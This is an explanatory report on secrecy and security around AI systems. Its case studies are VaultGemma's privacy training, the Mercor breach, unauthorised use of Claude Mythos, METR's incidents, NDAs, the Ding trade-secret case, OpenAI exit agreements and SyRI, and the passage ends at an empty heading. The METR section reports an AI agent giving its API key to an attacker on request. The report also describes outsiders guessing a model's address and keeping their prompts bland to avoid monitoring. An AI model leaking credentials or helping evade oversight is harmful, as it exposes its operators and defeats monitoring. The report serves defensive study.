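In 2025, Google published a language model trained in this way. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the model, which has a billion parameters. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training text and compared its output with the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation, while every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy showed some.

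The protection made the model noticeably worse. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 is a newer design, so private training doesn't account for the whole difference. Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. The large gap in general knowledge makes sense, because a fact that appears in only a few documents is hard to learn when training limits how much each document can influence the model.

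The guarantee also protects only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and treats a second copy of that sequence as a separate record. For a text with two copies, ε effectively doubles to 4, and the limit at 0.1% false positives rises from 0.74% to about 5.5%. Google's training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and with seven copies the formula guarantees practically nothing. So the guarantee is weakest for repeated text, which models are most likely to memorise. The memorisation test is somewhat reassuring, since it found no copied text despite the repetitions.

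### What gaps in the data give away

Differential privacy protects the people in a data set, but it doesn't address the IET's concern that the categories reveal gaps. Suppose that the makers of the factory camera keep this inventory:

| Category | Training images | Test images | People missed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 40,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Kneeling | 400 | 30 | 0 |
| On a ladder | 0 | 0 | not tested |

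If a test of n images finds no errors, the true error rate can still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. The camera made no errors in its test, but its error rate could be as high as about 0.1% for standing people and 10% for kneeling people. The makers don't know its error rate for people on ladders.

Differential privacy would probably make the kneeling problem worse. The training program adds the same amount of noise for every category, and that noise can obscure 400 images much more easily than 40,000. A developer who tries to protect the privacy of the workers in the pictures may therefore end up with a camera that is worse at keeping them safe from the robot arm.

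Extraction and membership inference are poor ways to find gaps in a data set. Extraction reveals only what the set contains, and a camera that only reports whether it sees a person can't reproduce its training images. A membership test may suggest that a certain photograph of a man on a ladder was not in the training set, but a thousand similar photographs may still have been. An attacker would do better to obtain an inventory of the training data, or to carry a ladder past the camera and see whether it detects a person.

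Nasr, Ahmed and their colleagues recovered training text but didn't use it to make a model fail. Skylight Cyber and Tencent came closer to what the IET fears, since each based a successful attack on a guess about the training data: a game's text for Cylance and broken lane lines for Tesla. But both teams were researchers, neither had the data set, and both exploited something the model had probably seen too often, rather than something missing from its training data. Their work is good evidence that knowledge of training data helps attackers, and it makes the misuse of a list of gaps plausible, although it isn't an example of such misuse.

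The makers still have good reason to keep the inventory from outsiders, since it is short and anyone can act on it. They can also start to fix the weakness it records by photographing people on ladders. Until they do, a factory whose electricians work on ladders beside the arm needs to see the third row before it installs the camera.

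## The Mercor breach and the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

Developers of language models buy training data from outside companies and hire outside testers, so some of their secrets are stored on computers they don't control. In March 2026 an intruder copied data from one of these suppliers, Mercor. In April a few people began using Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities. Details from the Mercor breach reportedly helped these people find it.

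### How a software package exposed Mercor

Mercor is a three-year-old company in San Francisco that recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Like thousands of other companies, Mercor used LiteLLM, a free library that connects software to AI services.

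The attackers reached LiteLLM through yet another tool. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, a program that scans code for security problems, in their automated process for publishing new versions. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they say they believe that the attack began with a compromise of Trivy, and that someone may then have taken over a developer's account on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions, which stayed on PyPI for about 40 minutes. Both searched the computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. (The Next Web dates the upload to 27 March, but LiteLLM's date is first-hand and fits Mercor's account.)

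The malware reached people who installed or updated LiteLLM that day without specifying a version. Developers can protect themselves by pinning, which means telling the installer to accept only one version they already know. Mercor hasn't publicly explained how it came to install the package, but pinning would probably have kept the malware out.

The intruder used the stolen credentials to access some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, Mercor confirmed that the intruder had access on these dates and downloaded data. Mercor told its staff about the incident on 31 March. It was the first company to publicly confirm a breach resulting from the LiteLLM attack, according to Hartman's bulletin *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), which is named after the group behind the attack.

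### What Mercor confirmed and what others claimed

Someone using the name of Lapsus$, a well-known extortion gang, soon offered for sale what they said was Mercor's data. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, saw nothing in the posts connecting the seller to the original gang. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) reports that researchers thought the attacker was more likely TeamPCP or an associate.

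Mercor (2026) published its findings on 25 June. They are much less specific than the claims in The Next Web's article and those reported by Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*:

| Subject | Mercor's account | Claims by others |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | None given | About 4 TB, including 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB database, and 3 TB of interview videos and identity documents |
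| People affected | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million specialists | More than 40,000, according to a lawsuit |
| Clients' information | A "very limited" effect | Clients' data sets and details of their secret projects, according to unconfirmed reports online |

The two accounts of how many people were affected don't necessarily conflict, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. The seller published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI. If these are genuine, the seller had some of Mercor's data, but not necessarily four terabytes of it.

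### Labelling rules and the clients' reactions

The Next Web lists three kinds of training secrets that the breach may have exposed: clients' criteria for choosing data, their labelling protocols and their training strategies. A labelling protocol tells the people who label examples what to do in doubtful cases, so it can reveal a limitation even to someone who has neither the data set nor the parameters. Suppose the protocol for the factory camera says to label an image "no person" if an object hides more than three quarters of the body. Anyone who reads that line can work out that the camera may not notice a person who stays behind a tall trolley.

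Mercor's clients were worried about competitors, though, and WIRED found it unclear whether the exposed data would help them much. Mercor attributes the limited effect on clients to many of them operating on their own platforms. That's plausible, because an intruder can't take files that Mercor never stored. But the company had a reason to play down the damage, because it was facing at least seven class actions by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). It also gave each client its detailed findings privately.

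Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely. Contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours, and a project leader told those on one project, Chordus, only that Mercor was reassessing the project's scope. WIRED, which had seen internal conversations, reported that Chordus was meant to teach models to check their answers against several internet sources, so the public learned about the project from a news article rather than from the stolen data.

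OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said its users' data was unaffected. Anthropic did not immediately answer WIRED's questions.

In June Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. But Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta said it had stopped using Mercor after a security review. This contradicts Mercor's claim unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

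### A contractor's access and a correct guess

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company gave access to eleven named partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and about 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model (The Next Web, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, 2026).

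Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source, screenshots and a live demonstration. Together these are good evidence that the group had access, but how they got it is less certain.

An extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* gives the source's explanation. The group collects information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search sites such as GitHub for details that developers have left unprotected. One person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through work for a contractor. The group then guessed Mythos's online location based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. According to the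 source, the Mercor breach had revealed details of that format. Bloomberg's wording suggests that the source and the contractor's worker are the same person, who would know what happened but would also have a reason to make it sound harmless.

Addresses that follow a regular format are easy to guess. Suppose, for example, that every address consists of the model's name, one of five usual version words, and a date. The name is in the announcement. If the date falls within the last 60 days, there are 5 × 60 = 300 addresses to try, which takes five minutes at one per second.

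The IET lists a system's conventions among the design details to protect, and in this case a naming convention apparently did help outsiders. But the address of Mythos would have been hard to keep secret even without the Mercor breach. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security chief who thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Any of them could have passed the address on. Before the announcement, Anthropic had also revealed the model's existence by leaving details of it in a publicly accessible database.

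The source said the group had built simple websites with Mythos and avoided prompts about cybersecurity so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The group also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models. On 22 April Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. It had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

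### Which controls would have stopped the group

Good access control makes a correct guess useless, because the server refuses anyone without permission. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes many of the necessary controls. METR tests AI models, often before release, so it handles its clients' secrets every day.

METR's central login system accepts only FIDO2, a standard that replaces passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device or a hardware token. This would not have stopped the contractor's worker, who apparently had a valid login. It could have made it harder for friends to log in as the worker from elsewhere, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether any of them did, so nobody can judge from those accounts how much difference stronger authentication would have made.

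An authorisation check would most clearly have kept the group out. If the server had checked whether the person making the request was allowed to use Mythos, it would have refused the request even if it was sent to the correct address. METR checks authorisation on every request, and only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or see its answers. Bloomberg's account implies that the supplier's environment lacked such a check or applied it too loosely, though Anthropic didn't address this in its April statements.

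Least privilege means giving people only the permissions their current work requires. A server can check every request and still admit the wrong person if somebody has given that person access to every model to save time. The group's claim about other unreleased models suggests that this happened. This isn't proof, because testing unreleased models may have been part of the contractor's job. But someone whose job included Mythos would not have needed to guess its address, so a narrower permission would probably have stopped the group.

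Separate accounts give each person, and preferably each program, its own login. When several people share a login, the operator can't tell them apart or block one without blocking all. It is unknown whether the group shared the contractor's login, so this control can't be judged either.

Access was revoked late in both cases. The group could still use Mythos when Bloomberg reported on it, 14 days after the announcement. At Mercor the intruder had six days, although by 25 March LiteLLM had posted scripts companies could use to check for the malicious versions. Replacing all of Mercor's credentials that day would have disabled the stolen ones, but the intruder might already have created others.

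Logging means recording who did what, so that people or programs can look for anything unusual. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that its own monitoring had not detected the unauthorised use. A monitor that looked only for dangerous requests would have missed this use, because the group's prompts were harmless. Checking a log of who used Mythos against the list of authorised users could have exposed the group on the first day, but the published accounts don't make clear whether the supplier kept such a log.

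If four terabytes were taken from Mercor in six days, as claimed, the theft averaged about 670 GB a day. An alarm on outgoing data should have had a good chance of catching that, though a company that handles thousands of interview videos normally has heavy traffic.

The IET also wants organisations to limit what intruders can learn once they are inside. If Anthropic's statement is right, this worked fairly well for Mythos, because the group could query the model but didn't reach Anthropic's own systems. It worked less well at Mercor, where one break-in apparently exposed information about a client's models that had nothing to do with Mercor's own software. Dividing information into compartments, as RAND recommends for developers, would also limit what an intruder could learn from a supplier with competing clients.

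METR limits what a leak reveals in another way, by using random codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models, even in conversations where everyone knows which model is meant. If the address of Mythos had contained such a codename, the group could not have derived the address from the announcement. An authorised user could still have told them the address, so codenames could only supplement a check on permissions.

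Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, is more pessimistic. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), he calls access controls "a policy, not an architecture" and says that policies fail. This criticism is fair if the only barrier is an instruction telling contractors not to look for other models, but less fair if a server checks permissions automatically, because the policy is then part of the architecture.

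### Evaluators hold secrets too

METR's controls did not prevent two incidents in the months after it described those controls, and METR (2026) disclosed both in August. METR sorts the information it holds into four categories. The two most sensitive include answers from unreleased models, models' hidden reasoning, keys to models without their usual safeguards, and details of architecture and training. The IET wants developers to protect some of this information, but they have to share it for METR to examine their models properly.

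The first incident began in March, when a METR researcher ran AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, on a personal cloud computer. The researcher had put them behind a Google login, but an AI had largely written the app, and a fault in it silently switched the login off. Engineers call this failing open. The factory camera is designed to do the opposite and stops the arm when something covers the lens. The app stayed open to the internet for several days, and an attacker found it, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI.

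The attacker asked an agent for its API key, the code that gave it access to a language model, and the agent supplied it. The attacker also added a login key to the computer so that they could come back. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of model access. METR had received the credits free from the developer, so it had no bill to alert it. Its staff were also used to running huge tests and seeing error messages that meant nothing, and its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding the limit.

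Logging therefore failed at METR, even though it had plenty of logs. Least privilege worked much better. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data, so the stolen key gave access only to models that were already public. The attacker got an expensive service for free but, as far as METR can tell, learned nothing confidential.

The second incident came closer to exposing secrets. In May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing their logins. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through a public website. The queries were supposed to return only published data, but a bug allowed access to unpublished evaluation results. METR had intended the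 database to hold only data about public models, but some results from sensitive models had ended up there by mistake.

The hackers tested this route in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything unpublished. METR took the website feature offline after the warning and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher then found the bug and reported it privately, and METR paid a reward. METR has since moved its public websites to a separate environment, so that a mistake in one of them can't expose internal data.

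Unpublished evaluation results deserve this protection for the same reason the factory camera's test report does. METR's classification was sensible, but it did not protect the results once somebody had put them in the wrong database. A developer that sends an evaluator sensitive material should ask both what the evaluator's classification categories are and how it enforces them.

METR wrote its account itself, although its security consultant checked the findings on the first incident. Some AI companies asked for minor wording changes before publication. The account is still far more informative than Mercor's. METR described the weaknesses after repairing them, when the details were of little use to an attacker but could help other evaluators avoid the same mistakes.

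Developers can also reduce the risk, since they issue the keys. METR could not have put a spending limit on the stolen key, because none was available for keys of that type. If the developer had capped the key's spending at the cost of the planned tests and set it to expire when they ended, it would have been worth much less to a thief.

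## Non-disclosure agreements: the Linwei Ding prosecution and OpenAI's exit agreements

Access controls on a server can block outsiders, but they can't stop an engineer from repeating what they learned at work. The IET recommends non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) for people who have to know confidential information. Google had such an agreement with Linwei Ding, a software engineer who copied more than 1,000 of its confidential files. OpenAI's exit agreements went further and barred former employees from criticising the company at all.

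### What the contract contains

Suppose the makers of the factory camera want to tell a customer's safety engineer about the printed jacket pattern that hides its wearer from the model. Their NDA might have these terms:

| Clause | In the camera's case |
|---|---|
| What counts as confidential | The jacket pattern, the test reports and the parameter file |
| Permitted use | Deciding where the factory needs light curtains, and nothing else |
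| Duration | As long as any camera with this model is in service |
| Exceptions | Anything that is public, that the engineer already knew or discovers independently, or that a law or court requires them to disclose |
| Remedies | Damages, and a court order against further disclosure |

The duration needs care, because many commercial NDAs last only a few years and a machine guard may run for twenty.

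An NDA binds only the people who sign it. If the engineer draws the pattern on a whiteboard and a visitor photographs it, the visitor has broken no promise. Because of the exception for independent discovery, the NDA also wouldn't stop a worker from talking about the arm's failure to stop for kneeling people if the worker noticed it by watching the arm and didn't learn it from the camera's makers.

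The threat of a lawsuit deters some people, but the contract is probably most useful because honest people can learn from it what they have to keep confidential. It is a poor way to recover losses. If a leak costs the company $5 million and the engineer owns $200,000, the company can recover at most 4% of its loss from the engineer. Those damages would go to the company, not to a worker injured by the arm. A court order can stop the engineer from telling more people, but it achieves little once the pattern is on the internet.

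### How an NDA supports a trade secret claim

An NDA also helps the owner of confidential information under trade secret law. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, such as requiring NDAs. A competitor who acquires such information knowing it was stolen can be liable even without a contract.

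Signed agreements are good evidence that a company took reasonable measures to protect secrecy. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict*, describes the standard as basic, good-faith protection and gives Google's employment contracts as an example. Waymo listed its confidentiality agreements as evidence of such measures when it sued to keep its permit file secret.

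The other half of the definition resembles the first of the four conditions for hiding a limitation, which is that attackers cannot learn about it in another way. The Act treats reverse engineering as a proper means, so someone who buys a camera and takes it apart does not steal a trade secret, although a sales contract may forbid doing so. Owners must also prove that their secret was hard to discover. Debevoise's *Trade Secrets Spotlight Newsletter* (2026) describes a recent case in which a federal appeals court reversed a $40 million verdict because the trial judge had put this burden on the defendant.

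A list of the camera's failures fits the definition less clearly than the camera's parameters do. It might qualify if competitors could learn from it which designs to avoid. But its value to an attacker doesn't count, because the law protects the owner's commercial advantage, not the safety of people beside the robot arm.

### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he promised in his employment agreement to hold Google's information "in strict confidence", use it only for Google's benefit, keep no copies after he left, and do no outside work that conflicted with the company's business. He also signed a code of conduct that required him to protect trade secrets, and Google trained all its staff on the subject.

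The company also had several technical controls. Staff needed a registered device and a second login factor. Data loss prevention software, designed to detect confidential material leaving the network, monitored certain transfers. Another program raised an alarm if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account was in use elsewhere. Prosecutors alleged that only employees whose jobs required it could open the files in question.

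Ding uploaded the first files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, sent him emails showing that it had offered to make him chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. Ding kept uploading files until May 2023, and by the end of that month he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company.

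The files described Google's AI chips, the machines that hold them, a custom network card, and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) mentioned over 500 files, and the superseding indictment over 1,000. The government later counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

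This material would help a competitor build a data centre but would hardly help anyone make an AI system fail. The case is therefore evidence about how well contracts and controls keep information secret, not about the harm the IET fears.

### How the copying escaped notice

Ding copied text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDF files, and uploaded those. Prosecutors wrote that this helped him avoid immediate detection, but didn't explain why. Presumably the PDFs no longer matched the files that monitoring software was checking for.

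Google did not notice an upload until December 2023, when Ding sent more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator on 8 December that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed an affidavit stating that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything confidential. He didn't mention the 1,000 earlier files. The U.S. Department of Justice writes in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the affidavit.

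Google apparently believed him, since he kept his network access for another three weeks. On 29 December the company learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It locked him out, searched his network activity history, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December to make it look as if he were in the office. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

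The logs had therefore contained the evidence for up to 19 months without anyone looking for it. Searching them on 8 December, when Ding had already admitted one upload, would have been an obvious precaution. Instead, Google asked him to sign another promise, although he had just broken the previous one.

### The verdict and what remains of it

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of documents. Theft requires that the defendant intend to benefit someone other than the owner, and carries up to ten years in prison per count. Espionage also requires that the defendant intend or know that a foreign government will benefit, and carries up to 15 years per count.

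At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers disputed Google's claim to have taken reasonable measures. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), they told the jury that over 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents in dispute. Some documents had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was in published patents. The lawyers' account contradicts the indictment, which described access as limited to those who needed it. Wide access also raises the risk of a leak. Even if each of 160,000 people had only a one-in-a-million chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 15%.

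Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) that the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. But according to the defence filing described in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), the jurors did not find 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets proven, which would leave the theft convictions resting on 15 documents. Evidently, an internal document isn't a trade secret just because every employee signed an agreement.

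Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June to overturn the theft convictions or order a new trial. On 20 August he threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay over $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too little for a systematic theft.

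Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Associated Press published that article a day after the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other companies.

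It is unclear how much the penalty will deter anyone. The sentence was far below the maximum, and the restitution is only slightly more than a year's salary in the job Rongshu offered him. Ding's lawyers said he never used, transferred or sold the documents. If that is true, the prosecution may have come in time to limit the damage, although the contract had not prevented the copying.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

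In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to disclose confidential information and never to criticise the company (non-disparagement). They were also not allowed to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

A former employee of the camera's makers who describes the jacket pattern to a reporter breaks a non-disclosure clause, even if they don't criticize the company. Telling the reporter "I wouldn't let my brother work next to that arm" breaks a non-disparagement clause, though the remark might lead a factory manager to ask for the test reports. Non-disparagement fails the second of the four conditions because it withholds nothing that would help an attacker, and it can easily violate the fourth because it keeps a warning from people who need one.

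OpenAI pressured departing employees through their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. For many, it was worth more than their salary. Someone who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised OpenAI, could lose all of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. An employer would normally have to offer something new, such as severance pay, in exchange for silence, but OpenAI threatened to take back what people already had.

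Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to cancel equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Former employees still had to keep confidential information secret.

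The company never used the provision, but that is less reassuring than it sounds. The threat alone could have deterred people from giving warnings, and nobody can count how many they withheld.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

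- Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested benefits.
- To set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
- To let employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against someone who makes confidential information about risks public after other ways of raising the matter have failed.

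Companies can accept the first three without revealing any secret the IET cares about. The fourth is riskier, because an employee who misjudges a danger could publish a working method of attack, which can't be undone. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They asked because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them broke no law.

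### What the law lets people report

Several laws limit what an NDA can forbid, and since 2024 legislators have written or proposed some specifically for AI:

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US, 2016) | Anyone | A suspected breach of the law | An official or a lawyer, in confidence |
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act |
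| Whistleblower Directive (EU, 2019) | Current and former workers, contractors and suppliers' staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill, 2025) | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers to the public, and security gaps that could let someone steal the technology | The company, regulators or Congress |

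The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people who report in this way immunity from trade secret claims. Employers have to mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts with staff, and an employer that leaves it out of an employee's contract can't collect extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

SB 53 bars frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, from making or enforcing contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who used it informed. But the protection is narrow. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer at the camera company who knew that the guard missed kneeling workers would have to rely on older workplace safety laws, because the company is not a frontier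 developer and the arm would injure one person at a time.

EU rules would protect the same engineer better. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the directive, which already covered product safety, to breaches of the Act itself. People who reasonably believe that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach do not violate their NDA by making it, and no contract can waive this right. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. But the directive covers only breaches of the law, so it may not protect someone who discloses a limitation that the maker has lawfully left unrepaired.

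Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It would protect people who report serious dangers to public safety that the developer has failed to address, even if no law forbids those dangers. This provision comes closest to what the letter's signatories wanted. The bill would also invalidate agreements that waive its protection.

None of this conflicts much with the IET's advice. A regulator who learns of the jacket pattern in confidence is very unlikely to exploit it, and an NDA that blocks such a report withholds the information from someone who should have it.

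### Testers who may not publish

Outside testers also sign NDAs and have less protection than employees. SB 53, for example, protects only a developer's own staff. In July 2025 OpenAI invited specialists to attack the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the company's test questions. Participants had to sign an NDA covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

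The case for secrecy is much stronger here than for a driverless car's reaction to a traffic cone. A universal jailbreak is hard to find, but anyone can paste it into a chat window, and it could do enormous harm. If the safeguard's developers need weeks to retrain it, publishing the prompt in the meantime would help almost nobody except people who want a weapon. A malicious person who finds a jailbreak won't sign an NDA, but the contract keeps the programme from giving such people a prompt that took specialists weeks to develop.

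Researchers object less to temporary NDAs than to open-ended ones. An NDA on all findings stops testers from describing a jailbreak that no longer works, or from reporting that dozens of experts tried to find one and failed. Outsiders then have only the company's word for how well its safeguards withstood the test. Shayne Longpre and colleagues add in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that many flaws carry over from one company's model to another's. A tester bound by one developer's NDA can't warn the others, so an attacker may be the first to try the same prompt on their models. Longpre and colleagues propose standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send reports to every affected developer.

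Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise for ordinary software. The finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor repairs it, and the details come out afterwards or when a deadline expires. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center normally gives 45. The main difference from an NDA is that the vendor can't postpone publication forever, so it has a reason to repair the flaw quickly.

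Deadlines for fixing flaws suit AI models less well than ordinary software. A patch either closes a hole in a program or doesn't, but a retrained model may refuse one wording of a jailbreak and accept the next. Ahmed and colleagues' method for extracting books still worked on some of the systems after 90 days. Ninety days is also too short for the makers of a machine guard to retrain it, test it and get it approved again.

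For the jacket pattern, the finder and the makers could agree on two dates. Within days, the makers would tell every factory that a certain kind of clothing can defeat the camera and that the factory needs a light curtain. They would publish the pattern only once the new model was in service, or after a year if they had still not fixed the flaw. An NDA with the same dates would work just as well if it let the finder go to a safety regulator at any time.

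## The Dutch welfare-fraud model: when secrecy was ruled unlawful

The Dutch government screened people for welfare fraud with a system called Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI). Unlike an employee who reports a danger to a regulator, these people didn't know what was being hidden from them. They didn't know how the model judged them, and often didn't know that it had flagged them. When campaigners sued, the government didn't show the model to the judges either. SyRI guarded public money and is not safety-related, but the government's reason for secrecy was close to the IET's. It feared that people who knew how the system worked would get round it.

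### How SyRI picked people out

The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (5 February 2020), describes how SyRI let municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and other bodies combine their files on the people in a chosen area. Dutch law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, debts, benefits and health insurance. The court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that didn't qualify.

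A foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and ran the files through a risk model. It then restored the identifying details in the files the model flagged and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who chose which people or companies should get a risk report. A report meant that someone was worth investigating. Agencies could not punish anyone based on a report alone, but it could stay in a register for two years. The person learned of it only by asking, or if an investigation followed.

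In court the state outlined the scoring. Each risk indicator was worth a number of points, with more points for rarer indicators, and a total below a cut-off produced no hit. The state did not disclose the indicators, the rest of the model, or the data it had used in each project. The law also contained no information about how the inspectorate had validated the model.

### The gaming argument

The state said that if it disclosed the model, citizens could adjust their conduct accordingly. Parliamentary papers had already given a few examples of suspicious facts, and invented points for them illustrate the state's concern. Suppose a sudden rise in a bank balance is worth 4 points, several lock-up garages 3, and several newly registered vehicles 2, with a cut-off of 6. Someone on benefits who secretly trades in cars scores 9. If they know the points, they can put the garages and vehicles in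 a cousin's name and drop to 4, whereas otherwise they have to guess what to hide.

But a person scores 7 if they have just inherited money, declared it, and rented two garages to store their late father's furniture. Nobody tells them which facts counted against them, so they can't give the innocent explanation.

The argument is also much stronger for some indicators than for others. Disclosure does little harm when the indicator is more or less the offence itself. Another published example was a person on social assistance with a bank account that the tax authority knows about and the municipality doesn't. The simplest way to avoid that indicator is to declare the account to the municipality, as the law requires.

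Disclosing an indicator does more harm when it merely tends to accompany fraud. In a 2005 project that preceded SyRI, officials compared water consumption with people's registered living situation in 65 municipalities. Someone who claims to live alone at an address where nobody lives, and who knows about the check, can defeat it by leaving a tap running. But the check will also flag honest people who use little water because they work away from home. Outside review is therefore often most needed for the same indicators that most need to be kept secret.

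### Why the court found a breach

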